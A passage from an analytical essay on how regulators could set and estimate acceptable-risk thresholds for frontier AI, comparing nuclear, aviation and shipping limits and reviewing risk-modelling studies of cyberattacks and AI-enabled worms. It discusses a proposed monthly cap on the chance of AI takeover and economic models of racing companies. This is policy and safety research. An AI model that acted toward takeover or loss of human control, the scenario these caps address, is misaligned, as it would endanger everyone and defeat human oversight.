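This is a good argument for a lower severity threshold, but extinction still counts, since any limit on events that kill more than a million people also covers events that kill everyone. The case for caution also doesn't depend on treating extinction as infinitely bad. Counting only people alive today, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year. Critics can reasonably question the 1 in 10,000 estimate, but the calculation based on it is sound.

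The simplest way to keep extinction in the assessment without letting it determine the whole result is to cap the severity. The MIT scale effectively does this, because its top level covers both a million deaths and a threat to humanity's existence. If the regulator in the example counted every larger event as a million deaths, the limit for extinction would be a one-in-a-million chance per year. The test would be usable again, but it would treat the death of everyone as no worse than the death of one person in 8,000. The limit also depends heavily on the cap, and becomes 8,000 times stricter if the cap rises from a million deaths to 8 billion.

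A regulator could instead limit the yearly probability of extinction directly, as the NRC does with core damage, without multiplying it by a measure of severity. Two models with different chances of causing extinction would then get different results, which fits the demand that results depend on probability. People who disagree about the value of future generations could still agree on a limit.

Another option is to drop the pass mark and require developers to reduce the risk as far as is practicable. Deciding what is practicable normally means comparing the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents. If the harm is unbounded, no safeguard is too expensive, and a developer would have to keep adding them until it had no money left to build anything. So this rule also needs a cap on severity, or some other limit on what developers must spend.

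A separate probability limit seems the most workable of these options for extinction, and regulators can use it alongside limits for smaller events. A regulator might set one maximum frequency for events that kill more than 50 people, a much lower one for events that kill more than a million, and the lowest for extinction. The regulator would not have to decide how many smaller disasters are as bad as extinction, but would have to justify three frequencies instead of one.

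## How is the acceptable frequency chosen?

Regulators in older industries have also had to justify the frequencies they allow, and most seem to have copied their numbers from others. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping, space flight and the handling of hazardous materials. It identifies three main methods: looking at risks people already accept, borrowing from another industry, and weighing costs against benefits, which few regulators had done systematically.

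### Risks people already accept

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and commercial reactors, proposed in a 1969 article in *Science* that acceptable risk could be inferred from people's behaviour. He compared the risk of death per hour from activities such as driving, flying and hunting with their benefits, and concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than risks others impose on them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that he recommended a ceiling for nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people a year, roughly the level people accept in routine living.

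By Starr's reasoning, the limit for AI misuse should be strict, because hardly anyone chooses to take the risk that a stranger will use a model to make a pathogen.

In 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested the idea by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters to rate 30 activities and technologies. The members generally considered the existing risks too high, so people may put up with a risk without accepting it. For example, someone may drive to work on a dangerous road because there is no bus. The sample was small and not very typical of the public, but the objection doesn't depend on it. If people behave as they do because they lack alternatives, their behaviour can't show what they would choose if they had some.

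### A small fraction of background risk

The NRC limited a reactor's added risk to 0.1 percent of the existing risk of death, which avoided the question of what risk people accept. The main weakness of this method is that somebody still has to choose the fraction. The method also needs a background risk to compare against. Natural pandemics provide one for engineered pathogens, but there is no record of humans losing control of advanced AI from which to estimate one.

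A further problem is that a limit on individual risk can't distinguish thousands of deaths every year from a rare event that kills everyone. This matters for frontier models because they could harm people anywhere, whereas the NRC's objective for prompt deaths covers people within a mile of the plant. Applied to all 8 billion people, the NRC's limit of 5 in 10 million a year would allow an average of 4,000 deaths a year. It would also allow an event that killed everyone once in 2 million years, because each person's yearly risk would be the same.

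### Curves for events with many deaths

Many regulators therefore add a limit on *societal risk*, the risk that one event kills a group of people. They often plot this risk as a *frequency-fatality curve*, or F/N curve, which is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the damage. The limit is a downward-sloping line on the same plot, and an installation passes if its curve stays below that line everywhere.

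The regulator has to choose one point on the line and its slope. On the gentler of two common slopes, ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. On the steeper one they must be 100 times rarer, which gives extra weight to disasters that kill many people at once. Suppose the regulator starts both lines at 1 in 10,000 a year for 50 deaths:

| Deaths in one event | Gentler slope | Steeper slope |
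|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 4 trillion |

The choice of slope hardly matters near the starting point, but for an event that kills a million people it changes the limit by a factor of 20,000. Regulators drew these curves for accidents such as chemical leaks, where the largest plausible event might kill a few thousand people. An AI regulator would have to extend the curves far beyond that range, where there is little experience to support either slope.

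Existing curves also differ. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency of an event with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on industry and country. Some of this difference may come from what each limit covers, since a limit on a whole transport network should be looser than a limit on one tunnel.

### Why the numbers cannot be copied across

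Most of the following figures come from Koessler and colleagues. The French figure is from Behrens and Özcan, who compare four industries in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*.

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
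| French nuclear power | Core damage | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, ten times stricter than the US goal |
| US rocket launches | Harm from debris, toxic release or blast | 1 in 10,000 per launch |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

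If the aviation limit of 1 failure in a billion hours were applied to AI, the number of failures it allowed would depend on what counts as an hour. One copy of a model running all year accumulates 8,760 hours, so at that rate it would fail about once in 114,000 years. If a developer runs a million copies all year and their hours are added together, the same limit allows nearly nine failures a year.

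A plane crash also differs from a catastrophe that might kill millions. It mainly kills people who chose to fly, and the number of deaths is limited by how many people are on board and on the ground below. Aviation's hourly limit is strict partly because there are so many flights. A regulator who applied the same limit to such a catastrophe would be using it without the circumstances that made it reasonable.

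The benefits also differ. When the NRC set its safety goals, it could compare reactors with coal plants, because both produce electricity. Koessler and colleagues doubt that any industry is comparable to AI in this way, and think that regulators may have to weigh AI's costs and benefits directly.

### Two limits with a duty in between

British regulators use two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and a risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. If a risk falls between the two, the operator must make it *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The approach grew out of a 1974 law on health and safety at work.

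Suppose each of 100,000 people near a British plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of being killed by it. That risk is between the two limits and means one expected death a year. A filter would halve the risk for 20 years and so prevent ten deaths. If the regulator values each death prevented at £2 million, the benefit is £20 million. The operator would have to install the filter if it cost £25 million, because that is only slightly more than the benefit, but could probably refuse if it cost £500 million.

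This arrangement gives operators a reason to keep improving after they have met the upper limit. But it is vague, because somebody has to decide what is grossly disproportionate. Behrens and Özcan note that the UK's nuclear regulator relies more on this principle than on fixed numbers, and so has to judge each site individually. Critics have blamed the principle for excessive caution and for holding back new technology. The principle also doesn't supply the upper limit, which the regulator must justify by some other method.

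*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to a narrow AI system, a neural network used to detect defects in X-ray images of welds. The team includes staff of Britain's Health and Safety Executive. A human inspection costs £350 per image. In a cheaper hybrid arrangement, a human checks a weld only if the network flags a crack or incomplete penetration.

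The network missed 2 of 64 cracked welds in testing, so the hybrid saves money on sound welds and loses it on the occasional missed crack. If cracks were the only defects, it would be the better choice when more than 87.2 percent of the welds were sound. (The comparison assumes that human inspectors never make mistakes.)

Their method requires putting a price on failure, and they assumed about £50,000 for a minor one, such as a leak, and an average of about £240,000 for a major one. They compared expected costs directly, so a pound spent on safety counted the same as a pound of harm avoided. The "grossly disproportionate" test is stricter, because it requires operators to spend more on preventing harm than the harm would cost.

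### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis can set the limit itself as well as the duty that applies below it. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators did this. The regulators chose aviation as their model because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They calculated the industry's benefit per death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping.

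Suppose, in round numbers for illustration, that airlines earn $1 trillion a year and 500 people die in accidents, or $2 billion in revenue per death. At the same ratio, an AI developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would be allowed 25 deaths a year, and 50 if its revenue doubled. But revenue is a poor measure of what society gains. A model might help scientists cure a disease and earn its developer very little, or earn a great deal from products that people would be better off without.

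A regulator using this method also has to decide whether it is worse to set the limit too strictly and deny people benefits they could safely have had, or to set it too loosely and let some of them die. Because the estimates for AI are so uncertain, the limit may depend more on this judgment than on the calculation.

### Who should choose?

Every method requires someone's judgement, whether about a fraction, a slope or the price of a failure. According to Behrens and Özcan, governments normally set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and companies have to show that they meet it.

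AI experts want the choice to be shared. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to take part in September and October 2024, and 166 did. Most of those invited were members of an expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the rest were AI researchers outside the network. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements on a five-point scale. A separate public consultation collected views that the survey might have missed.

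Participants generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, rather than companies or governments alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They also expected conflicts of interest, since a company might underestimate a risk to stay below its limit. But they did not agree on the harder question of how to justify a particular threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still lists setting risk criteria as an open problem.

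The survey never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its questions may have implied that they are. The participants were specialists in AI and AI policy, so their answers are not evidence of how much risk the public would accept. Starr would have objected to letting such specialists decide because, as Khlaaf and Myers West explain, he thought a technical expert's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. His view is compatible with the practice in older industries, where experts advise and a public body decides, but harder to reconcile with current practice in AI, where the companies do both.

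### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues accept that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably enough to base release decisions on a risk threshold. They recommend using risk thresholds instead to choose the capability thresholds that companies already apply. A company or regulator would first set the limit on risk, then model how a capability leads to harm. The capability threshold would be the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit unless the company added safeguards.

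Suppose the limit is an added 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Analysts think that ten groups attempt such an attack each year, and that without AI each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The model may therefore add at most another 1 in 100,000 per group. If a model that answers textbook questions adds a tenth of that, the developer can release it. If a model that can fix failed laboratory procedures adds five times the permitted amount, the threshold lies between those two abilities. To keep the second model within the limit, safeguards would have to stop at least four in five groups from getting its help.

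The main advantage of a common limit on deaths is consistency. A company that sets its cyber and biology thresholds separately may accept far more risk in one than in the other without realising it, and a common limit would expose the difference. Koessler and colleagues also argue that setting a limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Considering likelihood can loosen thresholds as well as tighten them, because companies have mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause a catastrophe, not how probable that is.

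A company could still choose its assumptions to get the threshold it wants, for example by assuming that two groups attempt an attack each year rather than ten. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each step of the attack, so that no single person controls the result. They also say that the risk limit should inform the capability threshold without determining it. A company may keep a threshold that seems too loose if the capability is very useful or the estimate looks unreliable. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but it allows some of the motivated reasoning that the limit was meant to prevent.

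### Marginal limits and a moving baseline

For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the marginal risk. A limit on total risk could be impossible to meet. If cyberattacks already cause more harm than the limit allows, every model would fail, including one that would mostly help defenders. They would set the marginal limit as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks.

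A marginal limit needs a baseline, and the baseline may change with each release. Suppose each new model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, and each generation adds 0.9 in 10,000 to the risk from the one before. If the baseline is the world before AI, the first generation passes but the second fails, because together they add 1.8 in 10,000. If the baseline is instead the world just before each release, every generation passes, and after ten generations the yearly risk has risen by 9 in 10,000, nine times the increase allowed for any one model.

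Including competitors' models in the baseline makes the problem worse, especially if a company also counts models it expects competitors to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that each developer could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

OpenAI's fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, prevents this kind of drift, but it doesn't limit the total risk if many companies each add a little. The NRC faces a smaller version of this problem when operators modify a reactor, and it considers the plant's total risk as well as the increase. An AI regulator could do the same for the whole industry.

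### Dividing a limit among models

Suppose a regulator allows each model a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe. That sounds strict, but with 50 models in use, and if their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about 1 in 200 a year. Over ten years it is nearly 5 percent. To keep the whole sector to 1 in 10,000, the regulator would have to divide the limit by 50, leaving each model 2 in a million.

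If the models share a weakness, the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower than this calculation gives, because the failures tend to happen together. But several models failing at once may do more harm than one, so the lower chance doesn't justify relaxing the regulator's limit.

Equal shares may also be unfair or easy to exploit. A model with a thousand users would get the same allowance as one with a billion. A developer could release one system as ten slightly different models and claim ten allowances. The regulator could instead give an allowance to each company, or divide the total in proportion to use, but existing companies might then leave nothing for a new one. A developer also couldn't make room for a new model by withdrawing one whose weights have been published.

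The regulator can also set either a separate limit for each type of harm or one limit for all of them combined. According to Koessler and colleagues, US rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), but regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million. The total hardly changed, but a rocket with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and 10 in a million from each of the others would fail the old test and pass the new one. A combined limit lets a company reduce risk wherever that is cheapest. Separate limits are safer if the regulator doesn't trust the company to compare the hazards fairly.

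### The AI Futures Project's monthly cap

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed dividing a much larger risk among companies. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes several ways for the US government to slow AI development, including a cap on the existential risk that each company may cause per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

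The worked example covers the period between an AI that can fully automate coding and one that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. The group supposes that this period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. It supposes that the cap could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Dividing the 40 percent among three companies gives roughly 1 percent per company per month.

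The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about the inputs and gives them only as an example. It calls the result enormously high and compares it with aviation's 1 in a billion. At 1 percent a month, a company would have about an 11 percent chance of causing a takeover within a year. That is more than 1,000 times the NRC's goal for core damage, which is a far less severe event.

A monthly cap also allows more total risk the longer the period lasts. Three companies that each stay at 1 percent a month for 18 months reach a total of about 42 percent, close to the target. If the cap stretched the period to 30 months, they could reach about 60 percent without breaking it. A fourth company would raise the 18-month total to about 52 percent. A government that wanted to hold the total to 40 percent would also need a cap on cumulative risk and a rule for dividing that cap among the companies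 when another joined.

### Two economic models of the cap

The economist Li Gan built two models on this example. They are useful for seeing what the example implies, but they can't confirm it, because they take its main numbers as given:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75 percent | AI Futures Project's example |
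| Chance of catastrophe under the cap | 40 percent | AI Futures Project's example |
| Longest delay before a rival catches up | 12 months | AI Futures Project's estimate |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed by Gan |
| Effect of safety research at its usual level | Removes 8.3 percent of later danger per month | Fitted by Gan to produce the 40 percent |
| Share of the industry's final value that goes to the race's winner | Half | Assumed by Gan |

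Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government can promise both a monthly cap on risk and a maximum delay of a year. In the model, the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows without further safety research. Meeting the cap would take at least 17.2 months of research, even with all computing power devoted to safety. The government has 30 months, so it can keep both promises if safety research is as productive as assumed. If the research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, the government cannot keep both promises under any rule.

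Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in this sense, so a government could announce a cap and a deadline without knowing whether the cap could be met in time. Gan chose the model's cap, about 1.6 percent per company per month, so that meeting it would take exactly the 12 months available, rather than as a judgement about acceptable risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) looks at why companies would go faster than the cap allows. Each of three companies gets the full benefit of arriving sooner, including a better chance of winning the market, but takes account of only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent. If the rule could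 delay them by no more than a year, the chance would fall only to 47 percent.

One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. This supports a limit that binds everyone, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the inputs. Gan chose the value of a head start so that the model would reproduce the assumed race. No value can do this if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. In surveys that Gan cites in the other paper, AI researchers gave median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent.

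### Competition and the cost of delay

The AI Futures Project chose its target by asking how far the United States could reduce the risk by itself without falling behind China, rather than how much risk people would accept. It suggests relaxing the cap if China speeds up. Khlaaf and Myers West had criticised this kind of reasoning a year earlier, mainly in military uses of AI. They argue that talk of an arms race lets AI companies and safety organisations replace established limits with weaker ones, and takes the decision away from elected bodies. They add that the result could damage national security, because an enemy can exploit unreliable systems.

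Khlaaf and Myers West point out that American engineers developed strict safety methods for nuclear technology during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. The comparison is imperfect because the NRC's limits applied to civilian power stations, while the superpowers were racing to build weapons. But it shows that a country can compete in a dangerous technology and still set strict limits on some uses of it.

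The reply is that delay also causes losses. In Gan's first model, one way to meet both the cap and the deadline leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers would get no service for the first 30 months and would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The loss is this small largely because the model assumes such rapid growth that most of the value comes later. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the smallest loss under a plan of this type is only 4.1 percent.

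Delay could also lead to deaths. If more advanced AI would save 100,000 people a year through better medicine, delaying it by a year would mean 100,000 more deaths. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. Someone who thinks the danger is anywhere near the AI Futures Project's estimate will readily accept the delay, but someone who thinks the danger is negligible, or that a year's delay would do nothing to reduce it, will not.

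A country that slows down doesn't necessarily lose its lead, either. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a government. Racing ahead might therefore give China the same abilities soon afterwards, while a slower pace would leave time to improve security.

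Khlaaf and Myers West rightly warn that choosing a limit this way can lead a government to treat the lowest risk it can achieve as acceptable. A 40 percent chance of losing control may be the best that one country can achieve alone, but that doesn't make it acceptable. British regulators distinguish risks they tolerate for now from risks that are broadly acceptable. A government could do the same for AI by publishing both the frequency it considers acceptable and the one it thinks achievable. Voters could then see the difference, and the government would have to explain it.

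## Can the risk of an AI system be estimated well enough to compare with a threshold?

A published limit is of little use until someone can estimate the risk it applies to. Reactor analysts estimate risk from the failure records of pumps, valves and generators. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that this method is hard to apply to AI because engineers can't easily break a large model into components with known failure rates, and the model may fail in ways nobody foresaw. They compare the task to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

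Researchers have adapted the nuclear methods anyway. Some estimate a risk only to within about a factor of ten, while others ask experts to supply the missing failure rates.

### PRA for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues, of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, call their method "PRA for AI". An assessor works through it in a workbook:

1. **List the hazards.** The assessor goes through the system's *aspects* one by one: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the tools and access that people give it) and the parts of society it could affect. Incompetence counts as well as competence, since a model can do harm by giving bad medical advice as well as by writing good malware.
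2. **Trace the pathways.** The assessor works forward from each aspect to possible harms, and backward from each harm to whatever would make it possible.
3. **Estimate each pathway.** The assessor chooses a band for likelihood and another for severity, and writes down the evidence and assumptions behind them.
4. **Combine the results.** The workbook turns the separate estimates into a report card for the whole system.

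The likelihood comes from a short formula, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) quote in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose a model can certainly write convincing fake emails from a hospital's managers. An assessor puts the chance that somebody uses it this way within a year between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and the chance that the emails then shut down the hospital's computers in the same range. Multiplying the two gives a yearly risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, which spans a factor of 100 even though each input spans only a factor of ten. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would fall in the middle of that range, so the estimate couldn't show whether the risk is above or below the limit.

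The bands at least show the uncertainty, and a systematic list may turn up hazards nobody was discussing. The list can also become very long, and Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios potentially overwhelming. Wisakanto and colleagues want decision-makers to weigh the report card with other evidence, as the NRC does with a PRA.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, the non-profit that graded the companies' safety frameworks, aims to estimate risk in dollars per year. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. They chose them from a much larger set of combinations of attacker, target and method, favouring attacks that were realistic, historically common and likely to change with AI.

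Each model multiplies four factors. With invented numbers for a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, the calculation looks like this:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5 percent | 8 percent |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$20 million** | **$72 million** |

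No factor rises by more than 60 percent, yet the damage more than triples. The AI's marginal risk is $52 million a year.

SaferAI estimates an attack's chance of success from its steps. It takes these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. In the model, an attack must succeed at every step, so the analyst multiplies together the chances of success at each step, given success at the one before.

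SaferAI fills in the column without AI using police reports, security companies' data and past cases, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. The column with AI is harder to fill in. The team starts with two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws), ranks the tasks in each by difficulty, and picks five from each.

Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated the factors for ransomware attacks on small companies. For each factor and task, they estimated what the factor would be if criminals had an AI that could solve that task but none harder. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to provide about 50 such sets of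 numbers.

The team combines the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws all its values from one randomly chosen expert's ranges, because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the rest.

For seven of the nine attacks, the models showed more expected damage with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. All four factors contributed, in different proportions for different attacks. But Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, and their results give several reasons for caution:

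- The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of completing a step. Their disagreement about quantities also grew with the difficulty of the task, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable AI.
- In the simulation for small companies, a few very bad outcomes pulled the average above at least three-quarters of the results. A system could therefore meet a limit on the median and fail the same limit on the average.
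- The models assume that attackers can use everything the AI can do. The estimates therefore don't apply directly to a model with working safeguards.
- Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, which some of the attacks depend on.

Finding experts is also slow and expensive. SaferAI approached 43 people to recruit nine, and they covered only one of the nine attacks. For the other eight, SaferAI had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

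Where the team could compare the two, the AI's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower, and the human and AI estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. A difference that large matters a great deal near a limit, and nobody knows whose estimates were more accurate.

In a small, more encouraging experiment, Murray and colleagues secretly changed 3 of the 12 probabilities in a model of risk without AI before sending it to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can spot bad numbers about familiar attacks, though one reviewer and three errors are little evidence. The experiment didn't test whether anyone can spot a bad estimate of how much risk a future AI will add.

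### Bayesian networks for cyber thresholds

SaferAI's calculation is a simple *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each item has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. SaferAI follows one attack at a time. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks more broadly, to model the factors, including defences, that together determine whether AI has pushed a cyber threat past a threshold. The paper illustrates the approach with phishing and leaves the choice of threshold to others.

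The main attraction is that an analyst can revise the estimate as evidence comes in. Suppose experts think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model makes phishing intolerably effective. Testers run a trial that would succeed 80 percent of the time if this were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false. The trial succeeds, and the new probability is:

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

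A regulator who had decided to restrict any model with a probability above 50 percent would now restrict this one. But the result depends on the experts' starting estimate. If they had started at 2 percent, the same trial would have raised the probability to only 14 percent.

The networks also become hard to fill in, because an item with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows, and experts have to supply most of the numbers. A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't easily represent cases where attacks lead to better defences, which in turn change the attacks.

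Analysts often simplify by treating the items as independent, but AI abilities tend to improve together, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts. A model that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. An analyst who treated the two as unrelated could underestimate the chance that a model has both abilities, just as someone who forgot that two generators share a fuel tank could underestimate the chance that both fail. The report also notes that the work grows quickly, since five items have ten pairs that might be linked and ten items have 45.

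### From elite exploits to billions of dollars

The clearest published example of a complete estimate is for computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the research organisation GovAI, considers worms that destroy or encrypt data and divides the risk into three parts.

**Capability.** The hardest part of making such a worm is the "elite exploit", an attack on widely used software that spreads without anyone clicking on anything and gives the attacker extensive control. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits of this kind developed by the US National Security Agency. Within three months, other people had used them in two major attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti take this as evidence that the exploits had been the main obstacle.

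Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Security has since improved, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. If AI made worms easy to create again, many people might be willing to release them.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had aimed it at Ukraine. Worse versions could plausibly have cost about $100 billion.

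They then defined a level of AI ability precisely enough to test. A model reaches it if, in a study, access to frontier AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They assumed that anyone could download the model and run it without safeguards.

To see how the parts combine, suppose that there are 1,000 such hackers, so that 250 could now make a worm. If 1 in 1,000 of those were willing to release one in a given year, there would be a worm every four years on average. At $10 billion each, the expected damage would be $2.5 billion a year. If 1 in 100 were willing, it would be $25 billion. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

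Halstead and Righetti's own model gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, counting only the first major worm. The 90 percent confidence intervals are wide, and the researchers want readers to treat the figures as order-of-magnitude guides.

They also asked cybersecurity experts and *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting events, to estimate the overall risk directly. The median estimate of total expected damage from worms in 2026 rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. This is more than the first figure partly because it covers all worms that year and includes the damage expected without better AI.

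Another question was better suited to a threshold because it specified an event and a period. The median estimate of the chance of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled if the AI ability was widely available. A regulator could treat such a worm as a reference event and limit how much a model may add to its yearly probability.

The estimate is less certain than the agreement on its size suggests. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and they had read an earlier version of the report, so their answers weren't independent of its reasoning. They disagreed strongly about how willing states would be to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers already are. These disagreements may have partly cancelled out in the total, in which case resolving one of them could change the estimate a lot.

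The median expert expected AI to reach the defined level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. The respondents answered between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was much better at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look conservative. When they wrote, nobody had released a Mythos-level model without strong cyber safeguards, so they don't consider their condition met. But they say it is hard to rule out that such a release would meet it.

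Their estimate therefore measures how much the risk would rise if AI had this ability and anyone could use it. A regulator would also need to know whether a particular model has the ability and how well its safeguards keep attackers from using it.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

Asking experts to estimate the overall risk avoids having to model each step. In an MIT study, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to have a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The study's severity scale counts a million deaths or $100 billion of losses as catastrophic.

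To compare this with a yearly limit, an analyst has to convert it. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 percent chance over five years means a yearly chance of

1 − 0.9^(1/5) ≈ 0.021

or about 2 percent. That is roughly 200 times the NRC's goal for core damage, and a catastrophe on the MIT scale could be far worse than a damaged core.

The 18 figures can't be combined into an overall risk, because one event could count under several headings. A cyberattack that crippled a country's hospitals might be a security failure, a malicious use of AI and a harm to infrastructure. If each risk had exactly a 10 percent chance and they were all independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent. If all 18 described the same event, the chance would be 10 percent.

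Judgements like these are good evidence that specialists don't regard the danger as negligible, and they can help a government decide which risks to study first. They are much weaker evidence about whether to release a particular model. The experts were judging the effects of AI in general, including systems that didn't exist yet, but a regulator would need to know how much risk that model would add.

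Nobody can check the figures in time either. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts can tell whether 10 percent was about right. The MIT experts' forecasts can't be checked until 2030, and even then the absence of a catastrophe would be only moderate evidence against them. Repeating a survey can show whether experts still hold their views after reflection, but it can't show that the views are right.

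A strict threshold may also require more precision than expert judgment can provide. An expert may have reasons to estimate a risk at 10 percent rather than 1 percent, but it is hard to see what experience would let anyone distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million for an event that has never happened.

### Three million runs without a failure

A developer might hope to avoid expert opinion by testing the model until the results speak for themselves. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time, and the runs are independent. The chance that it gets through n runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

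(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

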